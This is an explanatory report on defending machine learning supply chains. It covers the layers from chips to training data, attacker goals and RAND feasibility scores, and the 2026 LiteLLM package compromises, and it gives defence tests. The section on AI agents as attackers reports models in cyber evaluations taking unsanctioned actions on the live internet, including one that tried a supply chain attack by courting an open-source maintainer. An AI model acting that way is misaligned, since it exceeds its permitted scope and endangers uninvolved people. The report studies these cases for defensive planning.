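# Prioritising defences against software and hardware attacks on the machine learning supply chain

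## The parts of a machine learning supply chain and who controls them

A machine learning system is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from its weights, the numbers that a training process adjusts to fit data. Most organisations do not build one alone. They take a trained model from one company, code from many others, and computing time on machines designed by one firm and assembled by another. The machine learning supply chain consists of these components and the people and firms that make, store and deliver them.

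Supply chain compromise means tampering with a component before or while it reaches the organisation that uses it, rather than attacking that organisation directly. The practice is older than the current interest in AI. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a white paper by the British innovation company Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC), describes a 2020 attack on SolarWinds, whose software many governments and companies run. Intruders put malicious code into an update and so gained access to thousands of networks. No organisation can guard every component equally well, so it has to decide which attacks to guard against first, and to do that sensibly it needs to know who controls each component.

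### From chip design to answer

An insurer might want a model to answer questions about its policies. It downloads an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to run, and fine-tunes it by training it a little further on the insurer's own examples. It then runs the fine-tuned model on GPUs (the processors that do most machine learning arithmetic) rented from a cloud provider.

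NVIDIA designs the GPU and relies on other companies to manufacture it. Its *2026 Annual Report* names TSMC and Samsung as makers of its wafers, the silicon discs that carry the circuits, and SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung as suppliers of memory. Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble, test and package the finished products. Most of these seven companies are in Asia, and the report names the wafer makers and assemblers only as examples.

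A server maker then mounts the GPUs alongside ordinary processors, network cards and storage. Many of these parts carry firmware, code that is stored on the part itself and runs beneath the operating system. Eclypsium, a company that sells firmware security, told the US standards agency NIST that a typical laptop, desktop or server has more than a dozen components with firmware. The cloud provider installs the server, adds its own management software, and rents out the machine.

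The insurer then loads code onto that machine. NVIDIA supplies some of this code too, and says its software stacks run on top of its GPUs and CUDA, its platform for programming them. PyTorch, a free framework for training and running models, sits above that, along with many smaller packages from public registries such as the Python Package Index (PyPI). One of these might be LiteLLM, a package for calling many different models. Attackers have compromised LiteLLM before. An automated build system fetches and assembles the packages, often without anyone looking at what changed.

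The model's developer gathered text, perhaps paid contractors to label some of it, trained the weights and uploaded them to Hugging Face, the largest public hub for models. A third party may have converted the weights to a more compact number format before the insurer downloaded them. The insurer then fine-tunes the model on its own examples. When a policyholder types a question, the answer depends on all of these steps.

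In September 2026 NVIDIA agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. By NVIDIA's own figures, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion*, the hub has over 3 million models and more than 200,000 companies use it. The purchase had not closed by late October. Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia* puts completion in the first half of 2027 and cites a Reuters report that the US Justice Department is examining how the deal would affect competition. If it goes through, one firm will design the insurer's chip, write the software that drives it and run the site that supplies the model. Common ownership does not prove that one intrusion could reach all three, since the staff and build systems may stay separate, but a defender should stop counting NVIDIA and Hugging Face as two independent parties.

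### Five layers, and the trouble with firmware

For a defender's purposes the chain divides into five layers:

- Training data: the text, images or records from which a model learns, with any labels people have added, and the examples used for fine-tuning.
- Model files: the weights, plus whatever settings and code travel in the same package.
- Code packages and build systems: frameworks, libraries, drivers and serving software, and the automated machinery that fetches, compiles and publishes them.
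- Firmware: the code inside each device, beneath the operating system.
- Boards and chips: the physical circuits.

Other sources divide the supply chain differently. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, separates the software used to build models from the environment in which the models run. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), which agencies of the American, British and five other governments co-signed, adds third-party services as a category. A provider of cloud services or a model API (a paid connection to someone else's model) is better treated as a party that controls several layers, as discussed below.

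Most of these differences only affect labels, but the disagreement over firmware is more substantial. Plexal and GCSCC classify firmware as hardware, while *Threat Landscape for Supply Chain Attacks*, by the European Union's cybersecurity agency (ENISA, 2021), lists it as software. Both classifications have some support in NIST's definitions. NIST defines hardware as the material physical components of a system, software as programs and associated data that can change while they run, and firmware as programs and data stored in hardware that cannot change during execution. A model's weights count as software under these definitions, and defenders should treat them that way.

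A component counts as software here if it can be repaired by writing new data. Anyone with the right access can overwrite a package, a weights file or most firmware, but nobody can overwrite a transistor. Code in true read-only memory originates as a program, but it can't be updated, so for repair purposes it belongs with the chip.

Firmware should be considered separately from ordinary software and from hardware, because a defender who groups it with either will draw the wrong conclusion about how to protect it. Antivirus tools can miss threats in firmware because it runs below the operating system, where, according to OpenPROT's *Firmware Resiliency*, threats can persist and evade traditional security measures. Routine patching may not cover it either, since NIST notes that a device's owner may update its firmware rarely or never. Firmware is also stored in non-volatile memory, so wiping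 the disk and reinstalling everything leaves it untouched. Defenders can still do more than replace the machine, and NIST Special Publication 800-193 gives guidelines on protecting firmware against unauthorised changes, detecting them and recovering afterwards.

### Planted compromise and accidental flaw

A machine learning supply chain can contain planted compromises, which someone inserted deliberately, and accidental flaws, which are mistakes that honest suppliers shipped. Smith and Ingram describe one of each. In late 2022 an attacker uploaded a malicious package to PyPI under the name of a genuine PyTorch component, torchtriton. Python's installer installed the malicious package instead of the genuine one, and it copied users' data and sent it out. LangChain, a framework for connecting language models to other tools, had an accidental flaw in its mathematics component that let an attacker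 run arbitrary code.

The damage from an accidental software flaw can look the same as the damage from an attack on the supplier's build system, but the victim can trust the supplier's updates only in the first case. When the flaw is accidental, it makes sense to install the supplier's patch quickly. If attackers control the build system, the next update may also come from them, and installing it quickly could do further harm.

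ENISA counts an incident as a supply chain attack only if it combines at least two attacks, one on a supplier and one on a customer through that supplier. This definition rightly excludes the Centreon case, in which the hacking group Sandworm spent three years breaking into companies through outdated copies of a monitoring tool whose maker had not been compromised. But it is too narrow for this report because it also excludes look-alike packages, on the ground that their creators never touch a real supplier's assets. A company that asked for one component and received an attacker's substitute has a supply chain problem whether or not the genuine maker was breached.

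Published lists of incidents mix the categories, so totals drawn from them need careful interpretation. Plexal and GCSCC list five "notable examples", but one of them, the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA model, involved no tampering. Another is headed "vulnerability" but describes a package that someone compromised and republished with malicious files.

An accidental flaw can also let an attacker plant a deliberate one. Smith and Ingram cite misconfigurations in the build pipeline of TensorFlow, another framework, that would have let an attacker publish malicious releases. It is also hard to tell from code whether a flaw was deliberate. ENISA records suspected plants that turned out to be bugs, and a patient attacker could presumably plant a flaw that looks like a bug.

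### Four properties for comparing layers

The parts of the supply chain differ most obviously in the access an attacker needs. Anyone with an account can upload a package or a model to a public site, but inserting a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to a circuit, requires access to the design or manufacture of a chip.

The number of victims of a compromise depends less on the layer attacked than on where the attacker enters the supply chain. If an attacker alters a server's design rather than a single server in transit, the change reaches every buyer instead of one. A poisoned base model can pass its defect to the models that other people fine-tune from it.

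Backdoors, hidden behaviours that stay inactive until a chosen trigger appears, are a hard form of tampering to detect. Smith and Ingram reproduce a 2017 experiment in which an image classifier mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the stop sign had a yellow square on it. Such a model would pass an accuracy test without yellow squares. Tampering with chips is also hard to detect, and ENISA warns that the usual certifications and penetration tests cannot exhaustively find hidden functions in hardware components. ENISA also studied 24 attacks that took place from January 2020 to early July 2021. In 66% of them, even after the attack was discovered, the suppliers did not know, or would not say, how the attackers had got in.

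Provenance and checksums both help with detection, but people tend to expect too much of them. Provenance is a verifiable record of where a component came from and how it was built. It goes further than a checksum, which is a short fingerprint computed from a file. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that a checksum verifies a file only against its source, so the checksum will still match if the publisher's copy was already bad.

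Attestation is a signed statement by a device about the firmware and software it is running. Another machine can check the statement, so a customer can use it to test a remote computer. However, the statement can be trusted only if the device that signs it can be, and Plexal and GCSCC list compromised devices that bypass attestation among the weaknesses of the hardware layer.

The last property is whether an update can fix the compromise or the component must be replaced. Deleting a bad package takes minutes, but replacing a batch of bad chips means buying new ones. Neither fix reverses harm already done. Users of torchtriton could uninstall it at once, but the attacker still had their data, including any passwords or access keys it contained.

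### Who can act on which layer

Four kinds of organisation differ in how much of this chain they control. The customer of a model API sends questions to somebody else's model. A company running open models chooses and operates the model itself. A renter of cloud GPUs controls what runs on the machine but not the machine itself, and the owner of a data centre buys and manages the servers. An organisation can be more than one kind. The insurer both runs an open model and rents GPUs, so it has the powers in both columns.

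| Layer | Customer of a model API | Company running open models | Renter of cloud GPUs | Owner of a data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Contract terms only | Own fine-tuning data | Any data it trains on | Any data it trains on |
| Model files | Choice of provider | Choice of model, testing, fixed versions | Any model it loads | Any model it loads |
| Code packages and build systems | Own application only | Fine-tuning and serving code | Everything inside the rented machine | Everything, including the software that manages the servers |
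| Firmware | None | Depends on whose machines it uses | Attestation, where the provider offers it | Updates, signature checks, recovery |
| Boards and chips | None | Depends on whose machines it uses | Choice of provider | Choice of supplier, inspection, replacement |

An API customer's control comes almost entirely from its contract with the provider. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests terms that restrict the provider's use of customer data for training, grant audit rights, set continuity requirements and assign responsibilities. These terms are worth having, but they don't prevent a compromise and mostly determine who is accountable for it and how soon the customer learns of it.

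The data centre's owner can do far more. The same guidance recommends accepting only signed drivers and firmware, turning on verified boot (which checks each piece of code before it runs at startup) and keeping management traffic on a separate network. But even the owner cannot routinely inspect the inside of a finished GPU, so on the bottom layer it chooses whom to trust, as the insurer does, though with more bargaining power.

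All this assumes that an organisation knows what it is using, and many may not. Plexal and GCSCC surveyed 18 people from 13 organisations before a workshop in September 2025 and reported in March 2026 that 78% had limited or partial visibility of their AI supply chain. That figure fits 14 of the 18 respondents, and even if they had been a random sample, a standard 95% interval would run from roughly 55% to 91%. The sample wasn't random, the organisations included Microsoft, Cisco, BAE Systems and GCSCC itself, and some respondents shared an employer. "Limited or partial" also covers everything from almost no visibility to almost full visibility.

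The survey shows only that most of a small group with a professional interest in AI security could not see their whole supply chain. It doesn't show how common this is among insurers, or which layers people fail to see. An organisation will learn more about its own position by listing the parts of its own chain. The Australian guidance recommends a software bill of materials, which is an inventory of code components, and an equivalent for models and data. Firmware belongs on the list too. Eclypsium says that most organisations lack visibility into their firmware. As a firmware security company, it has a commercial interest in that claim, but any server owner can check whether it applies to them.

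## Working out what attackers want and what they can do

Which components an attacker would target depends on what they want and on the people, money and access they have, so an inventory of components isn't enough to identify likely targets. An attacker who can choose will use the attack vector (one distinct route to a goal) that needs the fewest of these resources. The same company can therefore be an easy target for one goal and a hard one for another.

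### Four goals and the layers that serve them

Attackers of a machine learning supply chain mostly want to steal credentials or model weights, secretly change a system's outputs, or sabotage the system. The match between layers and goals is largely inferred from how the layers work.

Credentials are passwords, access keys and other secrets that let a person or program log in. Code packages are the natural route to them because credentials are stored on the machines where developers and build systems work. A malicious package runs with its installer's permissions and can immediately send out any keys it finds, much as the fake torchtriton did with users' data. A model file that carries code can do the same. Poisoned training text normally can't, because a training process learns from the text without running it. A hardware Trojan could leak keys in principle, but the attacker would have to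 plant it, wait for the chip to reach the victim and then find a way to get the keys out. A look-alike package can collect the same secrets with far less effort, and publishing one takes only a free account.

Model weights are bulkier. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), puts the size of frontier models (the most capable of their time) in the terabytes, so a thief needs lasting access and an outbound connection that nobody watches closely. Code packages can give the first foothold, often through stolen credentials. Firmware is more useful to this thief than to the first one, because a foothold there survives a reinstall. Tampering with a chip or board makes sense mainly when the owner has isolated the weights so well that software can't reach them. Weights that anyone can download aren't worth stealing, so the insurer described earlier has only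 its fine-tuned version to lose, which may reveal something about the examples it learned from.

An attacker who wants to change outputs covertly would start with training data or model files, because a backdoor placed there is hard to detect and stays in the weights. The attacker could also modify the serving code to alter a question before the model receives it or an answer afterwards, though a routine update may remove the modification. Chips are poorly suited to producing one particular wrong answer, because the attacker would have to predict, perhaps years ahead, which arithmetic in which model would produce it.

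A hardware Trojan that gives an attacker access to a machine remains after the operating system is reinstalled or the model is replaced, and a defect in a circuit can pass for a design mistake. A fraudster who wants one insurance claim approved would not pay for such an attack, but a state that wants lasting, deniable influence over a system's outputs might, and could then use the access to alter weights or answers by ordinary means.

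A saboteur's choice of method depends a lot on whether they need to be able to undo the damage. A gang that demands a ransom has to offer a way to restore the system, so it will attack through software. A state preparing for a conflict may want machines to fail at a chosen moment and stay broken, and tampering with firmware or circuits suits that better. Poisoned data can also degrade a model, but the attacker has little control over when that happens.

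### Five grades of attacker

RAND grades attacks by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5. The grades apply to operations rather than organisations, so a capable hacking group counts as OC2 when it attacks without a particular target in mind and OC3 when it makes a serious effort.

| Capacity | People and time | Budget, up to | Starting position | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks |
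| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders start with access instead | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, one year | $10 million | State resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Leading state-sponsored groups |
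| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | $1 billion | Access built up over decades | The top priorities of the most capable states |

The budget rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. OC5 is for the handful of operations that such a nation cares about most.

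RAND puts insiders in OC3 with criminal syndicates because defending against either costs about the same. But insiders have far less money and skill than a syndicate and far more access, and the defences only partly overlap. In a supply chain, the relevant insider may work for a supplier, where the customer has no say over hiring or monitoring.

### 38 routes and their scores

The second part of the method is a list of 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Four categories are familiar from ordinary security: running unauthorised code, compromising existing credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing it. The other five are attacks specific to AI, nontrivial access to data or networks (such as wiretaps), unauthorised physical access, supply chain attacks, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and planted job candidates. RAND included a vector if it found evidence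 of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought the vector was nascent but likely, or if several experts reported uses that aren't public.

Each vector then gets a feasibility score from 1 to 5 for each operational capacity. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security staff, people from the security industry and 14 employees of frontier AI companies. The experts gave estimates, commented on draft scores and met in workshops, though most commented on only a minority of the vectors. The final scores are rough, rounded averages, and RAND discarded any claim directly contradicted by existing evidence.

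A score is the estimated chance that one operation of a given capacity succeeds against one average technology company. A 1 means up to 20%, a 2 means 20 to 40%, and so on up to a 5, which means more than 80%. The company has only widely available defences, roughly SL1, the lowest of RAND's five security levels. If the attack vector is beating a specific defence, the estimate assumes that the company has that defence. An attack succeeds if it directly helps the attacker get the weights, even if more steps remain. The estimate also accounts for whether the company has the weakness and whether the attacker would go ahead given the cost and risk.

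An attack that scores 1 can still succeed, so a company may still need to defend against it. If each amateur attempt had a 10% chance of success and 20 amateurs tried independently, the chance of at least one success would be about 88%. Real attempts on the same company aren't independent, because they all depend on the same weakness being there, so the true figure would be lower. But a public registry exposes its users to many attempts, and a score for a single operation doesn't account for them.

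These are RAND's scores for the vectors closest to the supply chain, with a few others for comparison:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking people) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Exploiting flaws that already have a patch | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Code and infrastructure incorporated into the codebase | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Services and equipment the organisation uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
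| Intentional compromise of the ML supply chain | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Vendors with access to information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Penetration of physical hardware security | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

For a lone professional at OC2 trying to steal model weights, tricking an employee has a 60 to 80% chance of helping, while tampering with the company's code dependencies has a 20 to 40% chance. If the two attacks need similar resources, a rational OC2 attacker would send a phishing email. At OC3, the chance that tampering with dependencies helps rises to 60 to 80%. A company that expects organised criminals therefore can't put off defending its supply chain, but it also shouldn't spend so much on this that it neglects phishing.

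The table is much less useful for comparing software with hardware. Code and equipment have identical scores in every column, but this doesn't show that tampering with a server is as feasible as tampering with a package. RAND puts equipment in the same row as services, so the scores may mostly reflect attacks on software services rather than altered boards. The row on penetrating hardware security doesn't help with the comparison either, because it covers overcoming protections the victim already has, not tampering before delivery.

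RAND also writes that eight vectors are likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 (a score of 1) but feasible for OC4 or OC5, though its table contains nine. The difference may be "military takeover", which rises above 1 only at OC5. The other eight rise above 1 at OC4, and include armed break-ins, planted job candidates, side-channel attacks (reading secrets from a machine's physical emissions, for example) and penetrating hardware security. None of the nine belongs to the supply chain category. This is evidence against the common assumption that only states can carry out supply chain attacks, but it doesn't show which kinds criminals can manage.

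Some of the scores are more reliable than others. RAND reports that experts' responses varied little on ordinary digital attacks but widely on supply chain attacks, physical access and human intelligence. Experts also agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. A state's tampering with equipment involves both a type of attack and a level of attacker that experts agreed less about, so the 5s in that row are among the less reliable scores in the table. On the AI-specific vectors, including intentional ML supply chain compromise, most experts agreed that nobody knew much.

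RAND's scores are also limited for three of the four goals, because they cover attacks on the secrecy of weights and leave out data poisoning and threats to a model's integrity and availability. Someone who can slip code into a company's dependencies to steal weights can presumably do the same to steal passwords or wreck the system, so the scores apply fairly well to those goals, but RAND has no score that applies to data poisoning.

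### What the 2026 extension adds

In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to the techniques and know-how behind AI systems, which can leak through a chat message or a glance at a screen. It keeps the five capacities and the nine categories and lists 44 vectors. Six are specific to insights, including former employees, shoulder surfing, and poisoning training data so that a deployed model leaks secrets when triggered. The other 38 differ from the original 38, because the new list drops some entries, such as password cracking, and adds others. The supply chain category grows from three vectors to four with the addition of "front operations and ruses".

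The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated software supply chain attacks highly feasible at every capacity, even OC1. They rated hardware compromise substantially harder for OC1 and OC2, because it takes physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a sustained presence that is beyond most amateurs. The report refers to its Appendix D for the full scores, but that appendix covers compartmentalisation, so the size of the gap remains unclear.

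The 2026 finding on software is hard to reconcile with the 2024 table, which gives amateurs a 1 for tampering with a company's code. Software attacks may have become easier in two years, the two groups of experts may have held different views, or the change of target may explain the difference. Limited access to a developer's laptop is far from enough to steal terabytes of guarded weights, but it may be enough to copy a training recipe. The change of target probably accounts for a good part of the difference, but what RAND has published isn't enough to separate the three explanations. Whichever is right, software attacks still rank as easier than hardware attacks for weak attackers.

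### Why the price of an attack misleads

The cost of an attack helps show who could carry it out, but that cost depends on what the attacker already has. RAND gives the example of an estimate that it takes $500,000 to buy or develop a way of running code through the Chrome browser. That figure is sensible for an attacker starting from nothing. States, however, often develop such capabilities, maintain them and use them repeatedly, so the marginal cost of their next attack is much lower than the total cost of the first.

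Suppose a capability costs $5 million to develop and $50,000 per use (both figures are invented). With development cost D, cost per use m and n uses, the average cost of an operation is D/n + m. The first operation costs $5.05 million, but over 20 operations the average falls to $300,000. When the attacker considers a twenty-first target, the $5 million is already spent, so the decision depends on whether that target is worth another $50,000. A company can therefore be worth attacking even if nobody would spend $5 million to attack it alone.

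This applies to hardware as well as software, though the differences described here are again inferences. An attacker can reuse a browser flaw until someone patches it, but a hardware Trojan is specific to one chip design, so the attacker must pay part of the development cost again for each new generation. An agent inside a manufacturer or a team that intercepts shipments, however, can work on many designs. Once a Trojan is in a design, reaching each additional buyer costs the attacker almost nothing.

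The formula leaves out the risk of exposure, which may deter a state more than the expense does. Every use risks discovery, and the attacker can then lose the whole capability, not just one operation. A physical implant carries more of this risk than malicious code because the attacker can't delete it afterwards. Attackers are therefore reluctant to risk a valuable tool on a minor target, which gives an ordinary company some protection from rare attacks. The company loses that protection if it becomes a route to someone more important, or if it is one of thousands of buyers of a compromised product.

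### AI agents as attackers

AI gives people something like a state's hacking ability without the expense of developing it. A model's developer pays to build that ability, and anyone who can get the model to hack for them pays only to run it. Events in 2026 show how much ability attackers could gain this way, although most of the evidence comes from tests.

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, and in a separate case an Anthropic model under test released a malicious package on PyPI. The insurer gets its model from Hugging Face and many of its code packages from PyPI. A break-in at a model hub becomes a supply chain attack on its users only if the intruder alters something they download, but users can download a malicious package as soon as it is on a public registry.

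Anthropic has examined four incidents in which its models acted against the outside world during cybersecurity evaluations, all built by the same evaluation partner. Claude, Anthropic's model, was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. It also ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on released models. The incidents are therefore decent evidence of what the models can do, but weaker evidence of what they would do in the hands of a paying customer.

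The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had an incident from 25 to 28 July. It was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks on which an agent has to find a protected piece of data, and ran seven models on them a total of 122 times. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the institute's technical paper as reporting 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the most serious, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to solve the challenge through a supply chain attack. It created a GitHub account and tried to win over the maintainer of an open-source project. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

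In this case, AISI gave the agents internet access deliberately. According to OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol carried out two of the unsanctioned actions, AISI wanted the agents to be able to download tools as a human attacker would. AISI had told them which networks they could attack but not how they could use the open internet, and it says this omission may have contributed to the actions. It had also switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

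Nobody had asked Mythos 5 for a supply chain attack. It attempted one, targeting a person as one step, because that looked like a way to finish a task. Defenders therefore also have to consider a kind of attacker that the four goals don't cover, one with no interest in the victim. An open-source maintainer could become a target because somebody else's agent is trying to get a file on a different network. The attempt failed, though, so it is little evidence of how likely such attacks are to succeed.

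AISI reported in September that, in simulations, OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply chain attack activity more often than earlier OpenAI models. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the software security firm Socket, describes the targets as simulated maintainers. It also cites a different simulation in which Astra had fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, with 34 across 54,218 tasks against Sol's 73. How often a model misbehaves evidently depends on the setting, and neither result is a forecast of attacks on real projects.

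What a model can do for a criminal is a separate question, and probably the more important one for setting priorities. According to OpenAI, Astra built a complete attack that escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer, and it combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user to full control. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the outside evaluator Irregular measured a 100% average success rate on its individual challenges in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular concluded that offensive use could pose meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Astra scored 52% on evasion, compared with 51% for its predecessor. If that pattern holds outside the test, the new model helps quick credential theft more than operations that must stay hidden for months.

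Safeguards keep some of this ability away from criminals, but may not do so for long. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's filters, so a defender might reasonably assume that OC1 and OC2 attackers will have the abilities of today's best closed models within a year.

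AI agents probably help software attackers more than hardware attackers, but this is an inference, because the results above concern software, networks and people. Agents write code, search for flaws and send persuasive messages, and a software supply chain attack needs little else. A hardware attack still needs someone at a factory, in a design team or next to a shipment. AI might help design a Trojan or find the right engineer to bribe, but it doesn't supply the physical access that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify as the obstacle. Firmware attacks fall in between, because agents may speed up the search for flaws, but planting an implant in a warehouse still requires physical access.

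Defenders can use the same AI tools as attackers, which makes the net effect on security harder to judge. AISI's engineers used frontier models to search their own research platform for misconfigurations. A company that finds and fixes its flaws faster could be more secure overall, but this is less likely for a small open-source project with one maintainer, even though other people's systems depend on it.

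AI also makes it harder to rank attackers on a single scale. RAND defines each capacity level by comparison with a team of a certain size, so a lone hacker with good AI agents might belong in OC3 for software work but in OC1 for anything that needs a factory or legal cover. A cautious defender can use RAND's software scores for the next level up, at least for OC1 and OC2 attackers, and keep the physical scores unchanged. This raises an OC2 attacker's score for code dependencies from 2 to 4. The one-level shift is a planning assumption that no one has measured.

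### The insurer's attackers

The insurer's likely attackers are mostly criminals, most of whom will never have heard of the insurer. The capacities below are based on judgements about who would want each one and could plausibly get it. These judgements don't cover how often anyone will try.

| Attacker's goal | Likely attacker and capacity | Likely layer | What would change the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
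| Steal credentials | Criminals from OC1 upwards, mostly untargeted | Code packages and build systems | Very little, as long as the insurer installs public packages |
| Steal the fine-tuned weights | An industrial spy or insider, OC3 | Code packages and build systems, unless phishing or direct access is easier | Fine-tuning on confidential customer records, which would make the weights more valuable |
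| Change answers covertly | A fraudster, or someone who poisoned the base model for all its users, OC2 or OC3 | Model files and training data | Letting the model approve claims as well as answer questions |
| Disable the system for a ransom | A criminal group, OC3 | Code packages and build systems | Being able to run the business without the model for a week |
| Influence or disable the system on behalf of a state | A state aiming at the cloud provider or at all buyers of a component, OC4 or OC5 | Firmware, possibly boards and chips | Insuring military bases or power stations, which could make the insurer a target itself |

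## Attacks through code packages and build systems, and what stops them

The insurer's most likely attackers are criminals who want credentials and get in through a code package. Such attacks reached users of LiteLLM, the package for calling many different models, in March and October 2026. Both times the malware arrived as an ordinary new version on PyPI. But the attackers reached PyPI by different routes, and several defences that would have stopped the first attack did nothing against the second.

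LiteLLM is attractive to thieves because machines that run it tend to hold many valuable secrets. A program that calls several model providers needs a key for each.

### March: a security scanner leaks the publishing keys

The March attack began with Trivy, a vulnerability scanner from Aqua Security that many build systems run automatically. Aqua disclosed an intrusion on 1 March and replaced its credentials over several days instead of all at once. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*, Aqua later conceded that the attacker could have used a still-valid token to copy the new credentials. On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP released a malicious version of Trivy. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) reports that the group also redirected 75 of the 76 version labels on the add-on that runs Trivy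 in GitHub's build service to the malicious version, so people who asked for an old version by name could get the malware.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), name three causes of the attack: the build system ran the Trivy scanner without fixing its version, every build step shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived publishing keys that any program could read. Dholakia and Jaff believe that the compromised scanner read the keys and passed them to the attackers.

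On 24 March, at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. They didn't change LiteLLM's source code or use its build system. The malware collected cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to a domain that looked like LiteLLM's own. In 1.82.8 it ran every time Python started, even if nothing on the machine used LiteLLM.

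The malware in LiteLLM was discovered because its authors made a mistake. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how each run of the malware started Python again, which started the malware again, until an engineer's machine ran out of memory. He traced the crash and published what he found. If the attackers had been more careful, the malware might have stayed on PyPI for much longer.

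LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) confirms the usual figure of about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined the packages. However, it says that anyone who installed LiteLLM without pinning the version up to 16:00 UTC, more than five hours after the upload, may have the malware.

The number of victims is much less certain. Hudson Rock, a cybercrime intelligence firm, analysed a 153-gigabyte stolen archive in August and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever* reports that CloudSEK, another security firm, counted more than 2,500 exposed organisations but stressed that exposure doesn't prove a compromise. SOCRadar (2026) adds that the exposure began before the 40-minute window. Some of the archive may therefore come from Trivy's other users, so 2,488 isn't a reliable count of the companies that installed a bad copy of LiteLLM.

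### October: the release process publishes the malware itself

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, a German trade press article, the project released from a private repository, used short-lived publishing credentials and signed its Docker images (bundles of a program and everything it needs to run). Only an account tied to one particular office laptop could publish.

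On 21 October an attacker got past all of these defences. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version 1.107.0.

Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, traces the attack to the master key for an internal platform for AI agents, citing the project's root-cause analysis. LiteLLM staff had accidentally published a file containing the key. They noticed months before the attack and removed the file, but did not revoke the key. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), which quotes the same analysis, dates the leak to 27 May and the attacker's first use of the key to 10 October, 136 days later.

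The agent platform held a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's organisation on GitHub, where the project keeps its code. The attacker could use that token to change any of the project's repositories, and used it to steal the tokens of two more engineers. The attacker then used one stolen account to start the release, another to approve it and a third to delete the logs, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*.

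On the day of the attack, LiteLLM suspected that the attacker had exploited a recently patched flaw and taken the tokens from log files. Two days later it added a notice that parts of this account were wrong and published the root-cause analysis as the definitive version. Much of the early coverage repeats the first account.

The package was on PyPI for just under two hours, from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, and poisoned Docker images stayed up until 14:20. Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, estimated that the package was downloaded about 49,000 times. There were fewer victims than downloads, because one build system can download the same package many times and security firms download malware to study it.

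The figure gives a rough idea of how many users took the new version automatically. Socket puts LiteLLM's downloads at about 23 million a week. If they were spread evenly, about 237,000 would fall in those 104 minutes, and roughly a fifth of those would have been the malicious version. The rest were presumably requests for an older one. Downloads vary a lot by hour, so the true share could be much higher or lower.

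### Nine defences against the two attacks

Some of these defences are for a package's users and others for its publisher. LiteLLM was both a user and a publisher, since it used Trivy and publishes its own package. The table's assessments assume that each defence was applied properly at the time.

| Defence | March | October | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning by hash | Stops it | Stops it, unless the user updated in those two hours | Change one character of a recorded hash and check that installation fails |
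| Waiting a day | Stops it | Stops it | Request a package released today and check that the build picks an older version |
| Limits on outgoing traffic | Stop the theft but not the installation | Stop the theft but not the installation | Contact a harmless, unapproved domain from a build machine and look for a block and an alert |
| Software inventory | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it | Pick a package version and time the search for every machine that ran it |
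| Quick revocation | Probably stops it, at Aqua | Stops it, at LiteLLM | Revoke a spare key, then try to use it |
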